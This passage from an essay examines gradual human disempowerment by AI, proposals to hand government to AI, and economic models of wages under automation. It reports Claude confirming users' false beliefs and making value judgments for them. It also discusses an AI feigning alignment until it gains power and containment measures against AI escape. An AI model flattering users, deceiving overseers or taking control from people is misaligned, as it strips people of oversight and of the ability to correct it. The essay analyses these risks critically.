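Norway managed its oil successfully because it had capable officials. A government that hands decisions to AI could lose such people. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen through policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers.

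Sahoo expects AI systems that select the news to favour whatever draws attention, so officials will face constant pressure to respond fast. Human deliberation then seems too slow, and agencies begin to skip it. Analysts who used to study long-term risks move to emergency work or leave. After some years people still have their votes and formal authority, but nobody in the agency can tell whether the AI's recommendation is wrong. The values built into the system also stay fixed while the public's values change.

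A formal channel for complaints might make things worse through what Sahoo calls "legitimacy laundering". Citizens would see that an agency records and reviews their objections, and accept further delegation without noticing that AI systems do the reviewing and almost no objection succeeds.

The paper includes a small mathematical model. Let C be the human capacity to contest AI decisions and D the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Each year

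C(next year) = C · (1 − δD − α),

where α applies only if people leave their remaining capacity unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based loosely on studies of outsourcing and forgotten skills. If a government delegates everything and stops practising, its capacity shrinks by 17% a year and only about 6% remains after fifteen years. With these settings Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates of decay give 40 to 50 years, and faster ones 8 to 12.

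Sahoo is reassured that the conclusion holds in all these settings, but the equation guarantees it. No term in it can increase C, so in the model, training, hiring or a public scandal could never restore lost capacity. Any steady delegation eventually brings C close to zero, whatever the rates. The model shows how fast capacity would disappear if nobody rebuilt it, but not whether anyone would.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. Those percentages can't be right, because the government spent trillions of dollars in both years, but they would make sense as prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even then, the figures describe budgets that people drew up, so they don't show what happens when officials delegate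 to AI. The mechanism is still plausible, because people who stop practising a difficult skill usually get worse at it.

### What people hand over to Claude

The evidence about individuals is better. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that kept the individual chats private. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

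The study looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone. Claude might encourage false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the user's colleagues are spying on them. It might also make a value judgment for the user, such as whether their partner is a bad person, or act for them, such as by writing a break-up message that they send unchanged. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment, and looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted a message.

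| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column's figure for actions is higher than the severe one because it also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. At the overall rate for severe potential to distort beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

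Most of these users asked Claude to tell them who was right or what to write, and they seldom pushed back on its answers. They also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to others. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

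The rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the serious cases. Users who regretted a message may never have come back to say so, which would make the figures in the last column too low. The study covers one company's product and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people defer to Claude more than they would to a confident friend or a horoscope.

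It shows that some people willingly give up judgment to a machine and like the experience, which gives companies a commercial reason to provide it. It doesn't test whether institutions will abandon people they no longer need. *Who's in Charge?* suggests how giving up judgment might matter more widely. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win, and their human members mostly pass on the AI's judgments, human values could lose influence while people still hold the jobs.

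### Care for people who are not needed

The second step of the argument is that institutions serve people because they can't run without them. One objection is that societies look after babies, who do no work, and pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, so usefulness can't be the only reason for care.

Drago and Laine's two reasons partly explain why governments support people who don't work. Governments can treat schooling as an investment in future taxpayers, and pensioners vote. Support for adults with severe lifelong disabilities is harder to explain, because many will never pay back what their care costs and they are too few to decide many elections. Many countries provide it anyway, which suggests that family affection and moral conviction also have political force.

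The objection shows that people can receive care without being useful, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that usefulness explain much of the care people get. Today, pensioners and people who can't work live among others who can. A parent who campaigns for her disabled son, for example, has a wage and an employer who would miss her. She would lose both if machines did all the work.

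But planters in the American South depended on enslaved people and still gave them no rights. Enslaved people couldn't freely withhold their work, so the second step of the argument applies best to people who were already free to refuse. Losing that power could matter a great deal for them.

### Taxes, demand and the people who own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes published online, denies that people as a whole would lose their economic power. Wages might vanish, but people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

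The notes make a similar point about culture. Machines may write most songs and films, but people with money will still choose among them. Some will fall for addictive or harmful material, as they do now. Others will see them do badly and copy those who are flourishing.

This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose influence, but a weaker one to the claim that most people will. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose work has no value. It expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. That would leave the ordinary resident of the data-centre state about as irrelevant as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar outcome, in which AGI radically concentrates the world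 economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely extreme.

According to the notes, a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would be unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all lost control, at least if their AI was aligned (meaning that it reliably did what they wanted). Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to reach a deal. The notes give a rough estimate that the chance that everyone would be disempowered even with aligned AI is about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is one person's estimate, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Kulveit and colleagues explain why each institution would replace people more convincingly than they explain why its owners would give up control of it.

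The same notes also offer a better version of the theory they criticise. In this version, many companies sell slightly misaligned AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who insist on truthful AI adopt it more slowly and fall behind, until they become a small minority. The Claude study gives this story a little support, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations that confirmed their false beliefs.

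### How well institutions served people before AI

The first step of the argument assumes that institutions mostly give people what they want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page cast doubt on this in 2014, after comparing public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect once they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but mainly because richer people wanted it too.

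If voters had little power over policy even while employers and armies needed them, AI has less democratic influence to destroy than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Some of the problems they predict would already exist, and AI would be a new cause of them. But the future would look worse, because the residents of the data-centre state were relying on their votes to get a share of the money. Deliberate effort would also be needed for a different reason, since merely preserving today's institutions would preserve their bias towards the rich.

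Gilens and Page measured influence over particular policies, but Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with the broader protection that people with very little say can still have because their work is needed. A government can ignore the average voter on tax rates and still keep the water clean and the schools open because the economy needs healthy, literate workers.

### Whether people would resist

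In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the theory in *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out conflict and includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They can also act on a prediction before it comes true, as when customers withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. This break could come before the technology does.

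The criticism applies to the last two steps, that losses reinforce one another and that people can't reverse them. It is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and the public who might stop them. But they don't show that the companies would usually succeed, and Jedlička is right that past technologies met more opposition than a smooth decline allows for.

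*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if the problem develops over years, most of the work can wait, because people will later understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable as long as people keep the means to act. In the data-centre state, residents would notice the layoffs at once, but by then they would have lost the power to strike and would have to rely on their votes. Sahoo's concern about lost expertise also suggests that waiting could leave people less able to act, although nobody has measured how fast a government would lose expertise.

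Jedlička's objection makes it seem less likely that people will quietly become irrelevant, but it doesn't show that deliberate effort is unnecessary, because voters who demand a share of AI revenue and workers who strike while they still have jobs are making that effort.

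## Whether people should keep control if machines would govern better

Jedlička expects people to fight for their influence. Some of the people closest to AI think fighting would be a mistake if machines could govern well enough. They favour a handover, the deliberate transfer of ultimate authority over society's direction from people to AI. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone choosing it, but people would have to choose a handover, so its proponents have to justify it.

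In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander considers whether people should hand control to AI that would govern better. Parekh's *AI* (2026), the first part of a newsletter series on the subject, explains that Alexander distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

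In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) criticises the idea. She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies holds some version of it, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside those companies. These estimates are impressions from three weeks of living in San Francisco and talking to people there, so the true figures could be quite different.

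### The case for handing over

One way to see a government is as a supplier of services. It settles disputes, keeps the peace, maintains drains and pays pensions, and citizens judge it by how well it does these things. Towns already let software time their traffic lights, and few people miss the officers who used to direct traffic. On this view, if machines could also draw up budgets and try criminal cases more fairly than people do, a citizen who insisted on human officials would be choosing a worse service. That choice would also harm others, such as an innocent man whom a human jury convicts and a machine would have cleared.

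Supporters of giving AI control often compare it to self-driving cars, according to *Scoop*, a report by Mills (2026) for the news site Axios. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

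The machines would only have to govern better than existing governments, not perfectly. Gilens and Page found that average Americans had almost no independent effect on national policy, and billions of people live under rulers they can't vote out. Someone with one vote among 150 million would give up very little personal control in a handover. Human control is also dangerous, since a handful of leaders could start a nuclear war at any time. An AI that reliably refused to launch the missiles would remove this danger, which no constitution has done.

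The comparison with cars is imperfect because a passenger chooses the destination and everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, while people disagree about what governments are for. No statistic could show that a machine governs better until somebody had decided how much liberty to give up for how much safety. The case for handing over control is therefore strongest where nearly everyone shares the goal, such as keeping drains clear or preventing nuclear war.

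Some people accept handover without wanting it. An employee at a leading AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence exists. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likewise says that the alternatives he knows of are unstable or worse, except for not building superintelligence. If they are right, people have few good options, but it doesn't follow that machines ought to rule.

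### Alexander's five versions

Teslo found it hard to get a concrete account of how a handover would work. Alexander's essay has five versions of a handover, with names that allude to familiar forms of authority. The table shows what people would still decide if each AI followed the model its name suggests.

| Version | What the name alludes to | What people would still decide on that model |
|---|---|---|
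| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army, which saw itself as guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 | Almost everything, through elected governments, until the guardian thinks they have broken the founding rules |
| President Claude | A head of government | Who sits in the legislature, and perhaps whether the president stays in office |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature with benevolent members | Perhaps which AIs represent them, but not what the laws say |
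| Night Watchman | The minimal state of libertarian philosophy, which prevents violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts | How to live, trade and associate, but not how to use force |
| God | An all-powerful ruler | Whether to put it in charge, and afterwards whatever it leaves to them |

The versions differ in both the kind and the amount of control people lose. Under an AI night watchman, a person might have more private freedom than under any present government, but voters could no longer change what the police enforce. An AI president would make many more decisions for people, but they might still be able to vote it out.

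The Turkish example also shows why limited guardianship may not stay limited. The army left most decisions to elected politicians in ordinary years. But the generals themselves judged when the republic was in danger, so every elected government had to consider what they would tolerate.

Teslo believes that Alexander favours the fifth version. In the passage she quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. A benevolent AI might leave people a great deal to decide, since they enjoy deciding things, but they would have no way to insist on it.

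### The division of power in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more detailed plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Alexander, who wrote some of it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan is a story about what should happen, in which America makes only good choices while every other country pursues its own interests.

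In the story, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to keep AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The forecasters estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries then let AI improve in step until the mid-2030s, when they pause development at roughly the level of the greatest human geniuses. These AIs work on alignment inside guarded buildings, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

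Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand over what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. People keep the "policy layer". An American president or Chinese leader still makes the day-to-day decisions, but the AI that controls the missiles refuses to cooperate if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason. Of Alexander's five versions, this is closest to the Kemalist one.

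The forecasters want the handover because the remaining dangers would come from people. A government might break the treaty, much as Russia and the United States let their nuclear arms agreements lapse. It might also train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, though the forecasters think this would take more than a decade to become decisive. An aligned AI with the final say over weapons could prevent either from ending in catastrophe.

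The two layers are harder to separate than the plan suggests. Suppose a president sends troops into a state after a disputed election and says the governor is leading a rebellion. The governor says the president is staging a coup. An AI whose job is to stop coups has to decide which of them is right, and that decision settles the election. Generals and judges face the same choice today and may well choose worse, which counts in the plan's favour. But people would control policy only as long as the AI judged their actions to be policy rather than a coup.

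People would also be unable to follow some decisions even before the handover. Astral Codex Ten predicts that each country will give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". Citizens could know what their side had asked for without understanding what it had given up in return.

### Consent and democratic legitimacy

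Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and at what point most of humanity would agree to it. This is a difficult question for "AI 2040", in which America and China run the central agreement and other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in return for a share of the benefits. About four-fifths of the world's people live in those other countries, and most of the rest are Chinese citizens, who don't elect their leaders.

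In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) writes that no public has voted to build AGI, and that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build it. Companies consult the public on narrower questions. For example, Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic remained free to decide whether and how to use their input.

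A supporter of handover could reply that this shows only that a handover would need a vote. Democracies already keep some decisions from politicians, and voters accept it. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates because elected ministers are tempted to cut them before an election. If voters may delegate monetary policy, it is hard to see why they couldn't delegate control of missiles.

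Voters can choose to hand power to machines, but the choice may be harder to undo than earlier delegations. A legislature that regrets making a central bank independent can pass a law to reverse it, whereas voters who permanently gave up control of the armed forces would also bind grandchildren who had no vote. The forecasters hope that by the 2030s trustworthy AI advisers will convince voters and politicians which policies work. Voters would then be taking advice about the handover from machines much like those that would receive the power, and their decision would be worth little unless they had good independent reasons to trust that advice.

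A vote to hand control to AI would probably fail at present. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Opinion polls about AI often ask about more immediate concerns than handing over control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs. Someone could hold both opinions and still want an AI to guard nuclear missiles. Support for a handover would also depend heavily on how the question was worded. "Should an AI be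 able to block an unprovoked nuclear strike?" would surely get more support than "Should AI rule humanity?", though both describe versions of a handover.

### Whether anyone could verify benevolence

Every defence of handing control to AI depends on the AI being aligned. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish this. An AI that wanted power and understood its situation would have every reason to behave well until it gained power, so years of good behaviour are weaker evidence of alignment than they would be for a person who can't keep up an act for so long.

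The early safeguards in "AI 2040" don't assume that the AIs are trustworthy. Guards search people for storage devices as they enter and leave the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades. Researchers deliberately create misaligned AIs under tight control and study how they behave. Astral Codex Ten admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan delays building one. In the best case, the genius-level AIs would invent a more mathematical kind of AI, and researchers could prove that it was aligned, or at least that it would accept correction.

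Computers could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agree on a short, exact statement of it. People have not agreed on what it means to be good for humanity, so even a flawless proof that an AI meets some definition would leave them arguing about the definition.

Jack Despain Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) argues that perfect alignment is impossible. Some AI researchers hope to align a machine with people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhou says nobody has such a volition. He describes each person, group and AI as a coalition of wills competing for control, and argues that any permanent settlement among them creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it.

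This is a good objection to an AI that arranges the whole world. In a democracy, the losers have a reason to accept defeat because they can try again at the next election, but in Alexander's fifth version there need not be another election. The objection is weaker against a guardian with one narrow job. An AI could refuse an unprovoked nuclear launch without working out what humanity would want after a thousand years of thought, though it would still have to determine what counts as unprovoked, which governments have disagreed about.

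### A decision that people can't take back

How sure people should be before a handover depends on whether they could reverse it. Suppose that p is the chance that the AI is benevolent. A benevolent AI makes life better by g each year for T years, and a bad one makes it worse by h each year until people take back control after R years. Handover then has a positive expected value if

p · g · T > (1 − p) · h · R.

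Suppose that, over 100 years, a bad AI would do ten times as much harm each year as a good one would do good. If people could notice a mistake and undo it within five years, handing over control would be worth the risk if p, the probability that the AI is good, were above one third. If they could never undo it, p would have to exceed about 91%.

The same calculation shows the value of waiting. If one good year counts as 1, an irreversible handover at p = 0.8 has an expected value of −120. If ten more years of research raised p to 0.95, the expected value over the remaining 90 years would be about +40. These numbers are invented and leave out the risks of the waiting period. Alexander would insist on including those risks, because he thinks the danger from AI falls with each year of alignment research while the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics accumulates.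 He expects it to take decades for the two dangers to become equal.

Irreversibility still matters even if a truly benevolent AI would return power to people who asked for it, because people could rely on this only if the AI was benevolent, when they would least need the power back. Zhou half hopes for such a return when he writes that the machine may remember people's words and "hand the pen right back". A bad AI would refuse, and a well-meaning one might too if it thought people would misuse the power. People might also no longer know how to govern, if Sahoo is right that officials lose the ability to judge decisions they have stopped making.

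For a handover to be reversible, some group of people would need the practical means to switch the AI off or overrule it, and enough knowledge to tell when they should. This would make the handover safer, but it would also restore part of the danger the handover was meant to remove, since whoever had that power could threaten to use it.

### Self-direction and the perfect adviser

Zhou would oppose handing government to an AI even if the other objections had been answered because people had voted for it, the AI was benevolent, and they could cancel the handover at any time. He doesn't want to outsource his own mind or his society's to a machine, and he thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves. Better results can't answer this objection, because it is about the value of directing one's own life.

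The question is easier to judge for one person. Suppose Ana, who is thirty, has an AI adviser that is better than she is at every decision about her life. It can identify which job would suit her, which of her symptoms to worry about and which of two men she would be happier with. She could rely on it in several ways.

She might listen to the advice and then decide. Hardly anyone would object to that, since she directs her life as much as before and knows more. She might instead follow the advice every time while remaining free to stop. Her consent is still real because she renews it each day, but she may find it hard to tell whether the adviser deserves her trust. She can check whether her headaches went away, but her satisfaction proves little if the adviser has also spent ten years shaping what she wants. Some of Claude's users were also pleased with conversations that misled them.

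Or she might sign over the legal power to decide. This would resemble an American conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of an adult who can't manage them alone. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years, until a court ended it in 2021. During that time she released albums and performed in Las Vegas. A person under a conservatorship may be well looked after, but she has to persuade somebody else that she is fit to run her own life.

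A court needs evidence of incapacity before it imposes a conservatorship. Someone else's better judgment isn't enough, so an accountant can't take control of a client's bank account just because they would manage the money better. Ana is as capable as she ever was. Handing control to machines would extend conservatorship to competent adults because a better decision-maker had appeared, a reason most legal systems rightly reject.

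A supporter could answer that parents overrule a toddler who wants to run into the road because they understand so much more than the toddler does, and a superintelligence might be further ahead of Ana than her parents were when she was two. But good parents use their authority to raise someone who will no longer need it. None of the five versions includes a stage when people take over from the AI, unless it also makes them far more capable than they are now.

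What Ana loses also depends on what she is deciding. If the adviser chooses the dose of her antibiotics, she loses nothing worth having, because the right dose doesn't depend on her choosing it. But a choice between a career in music and one near her ailing father may have no right answer apart from the one she makes and stands by. Berlin thought many political choices were like the career choice. If he was right, a society could automate its flood defences and even its missile safeguards with little loss of self-direction, but it would lose more if a machine chose between mercy and justice for it, even if the machine chose well.

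The value of self-direction still has limits. If Ana's own choices would kill her or someone else, few people would defend her right to make every one of them unaided. Zhou's objection gives people a reason to accept somewhat worse government so that they can run it themselves. It is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of nuclear war, because the people killed would lose their self-direction too.

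### What the AI companies say

The leaders of the largest AI companies mostly reject, in public, the idea of handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with such a "handover". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference in November 2026. Elon Musk is an exception. According to Mills, he recently repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors", though he has backed technology that connects human brains to computers so that people keep some advantage.

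Mills reported on November 25 that belief in handover was common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

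The report quotes several of Amodei's own remarks:

- In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he suggested that AI systems could lead scientific research and give orders to human assistants.
- In an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.

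He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered within hours. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a dictator might decide faster but that speed wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its story.

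The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial. He argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh notes, for example, that co-founder Tom Brown spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Williams adds that handover is a mainstream view among effective altruists, whose movement strongly influences AI safety and especially Anthropic.

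Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion about Amodei. He finds the denial consistent with every public statement by Amodei that he knows of, and doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval. He also thinks the anonymous "top AI executives" in the Axios story are mostly giving a line that comes from OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic had its own reasons to avoid an unpopular position, since it had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before.

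Amodei's distinction covers most of the remarks Mills collected. A self-driving car doesn't govern anyone, and neither does an AI that supervises a laboratory. The passage about distributing resources is different, because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. Amodei offered this as one possibility among others, so the passage doesn't prove that he wants it, but his denial would be more convincing if he had explained the passage.

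Automating AI development can also lead to government by AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. An AI that designs its successors could influence what those successors value, and so what they do with any authority they receive. Amodei acknowledges this danger, and wrote in the same post that people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that develops new AI and that companies may need to slow or stop some of this work.

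Lovely objects that Amodei puts democratic control too far in the future. Amodei has discussed letting representative governments help write Claude's principles, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. He told CBS in September that some joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction, but "the work of years". He has also written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, private companies would make the most important decisions before the public had any formal say, and most people would have as little control as they would if it had been handed to machines.

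Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, thinks the industry's problem goes deeper than any one executive's beliefs. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they like it. Ball said he despised the view, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied holding it.

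His remedies are mostly about attitude. He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities, becoming "a man expanded" instead of giving up control. He also says the industry lacks a positive vision of future institutions and wants it to develop one. He doesn't explain how a person using AI would keep up with an AI working alone. He concedes that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many of the basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

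Ball's better argument is that people who expect displacement have a poor record on timing. He said that anyone who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago and heard a description of today's AI would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

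## Whether human work keeps its economic value

The old principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to doubt that machines will put everyone out of work, even if they come to do every job better. It says that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up least, even if one of them is better at everything. Economists usually apply the principle to trade between countries, but it applies just as well to a person and a data centre. It doesn't guarantee that the person's job pays enough to live on.

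### A job at a tenth of the price

Suppose an hour on a certain set of chips (a compute-hour) produces either 100 reports or 10 software repairs, and a person produces one of either in an hour. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each repair, while a person gives up only one. If ten people each spend an hour on repairs instead of reports, they write ten fewer reports but free a compute-hour, which produces 100 more. The net gain is 90 reports, so the people should do the repairs.

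The same numbers limit their pay. An employer can get a repair for a tenth of a compute-hour, so nobody will pay a person more than $10 for an hour of repairs if a compute-hour costs $100, or more than $1 if it costs $10, even though the person's comparative advantage is the same at either price.

This ceiling could fall quickly if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload keeps falling at least fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues get that estimate by multiplying yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware and about 3 times from more efficient algorithms, then rounding down. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, and the repairer's $10 ceiling would fall to about 16 cents in three. The prices AI companies charge for a given level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023. But the estimate only covers work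 that AI can already do. More advanced models may need much more computing, and in fields such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders may spend their savings on running more AI.

Lower pay wouldn't necessarily make the repairer poorer, because the things machines produce would get cheaper too. Suppose that when a compute-hour costs $100, the repairer earns $10 an hour, a repair costs $10 and a report costs $1. If the price of a compute-hour falls to $10, the repairer's pay and both other prices also fall tenfold, so an hour's pay still buys one repair or ten reports. But the repairer would be poorer if something they need, such as land, didn't get cheaper. If rent stayed at $1,000 a month, they would have to work 1,000 hours to pay it instead of 100, which is more hours than there are in a month.

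### How wages could collapse before machines can do everything

In this example, machines can already do every job. Today people and machines still depend on each other, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how that could change. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises exponentially over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks also complement one another, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

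Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (such as machines and computers), L the amount of labour, and A the level of technology. In their main simulations Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can stand in for another, at 0.5. Output is then

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

This equation holds as long as labour is scarce. Once Φ reaches K/(K + L), there are too few human-only tasks to keep everyone busy, so some people work alongside machines on tasks that either could do. Output becomes

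Y = A · (K + L).

An extra worker now adds exactly as much as an extra unit of capital, and the wage drops to A, the return on capital. This can happen well before machines can do everything. In one illustration, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages start to fall soon afterwards, and have lost about 85% of their value by the time machines can do 91% of tasks. They fall even though people can still do some tasks that machines can't, because too many people are available to do those tasks.

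Investment pushes wages up, because more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation moves too fast, wages may fall even though machines never learn to do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race.

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
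|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

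In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows 18% a year while wages stay flat. Under the simulations' starting values, the wage would fall 64%, from about 1.40 at the outset to 0.50 after full automation. In a version of the model where people differ in skill, a shrinking group who can still outperform machines earn more and more before full automation, while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital.

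The results depend heavily on whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh offer the brain's finite computing power as a reason to think it does. If there is no maximum and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. Nobody knows how many such tasks there are, so the model is more useful for showing what wages depend on than for predicting them.

### Restrepo on workers who would not be missed

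The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, models the long-run economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, logistics and national security as examples. Other work is "supplementary", perhaps including hospitality, crafts and the work of judges. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

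This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that people should specialise in repairs and leave the reports to machines. Restrepo answers that the number of people is limited while computing power keeps growing. If only people did repairs, machines would write more and more reports while the number of repairs stayed the same. An economy that needs both would soon have more reports than it could use, so some machines would be switched to repairs. From then on, a person who does a repair saves only the computing that a machine would have used.

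If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A · (Q + the sum over all skills s of CEU(s) · H(s)).

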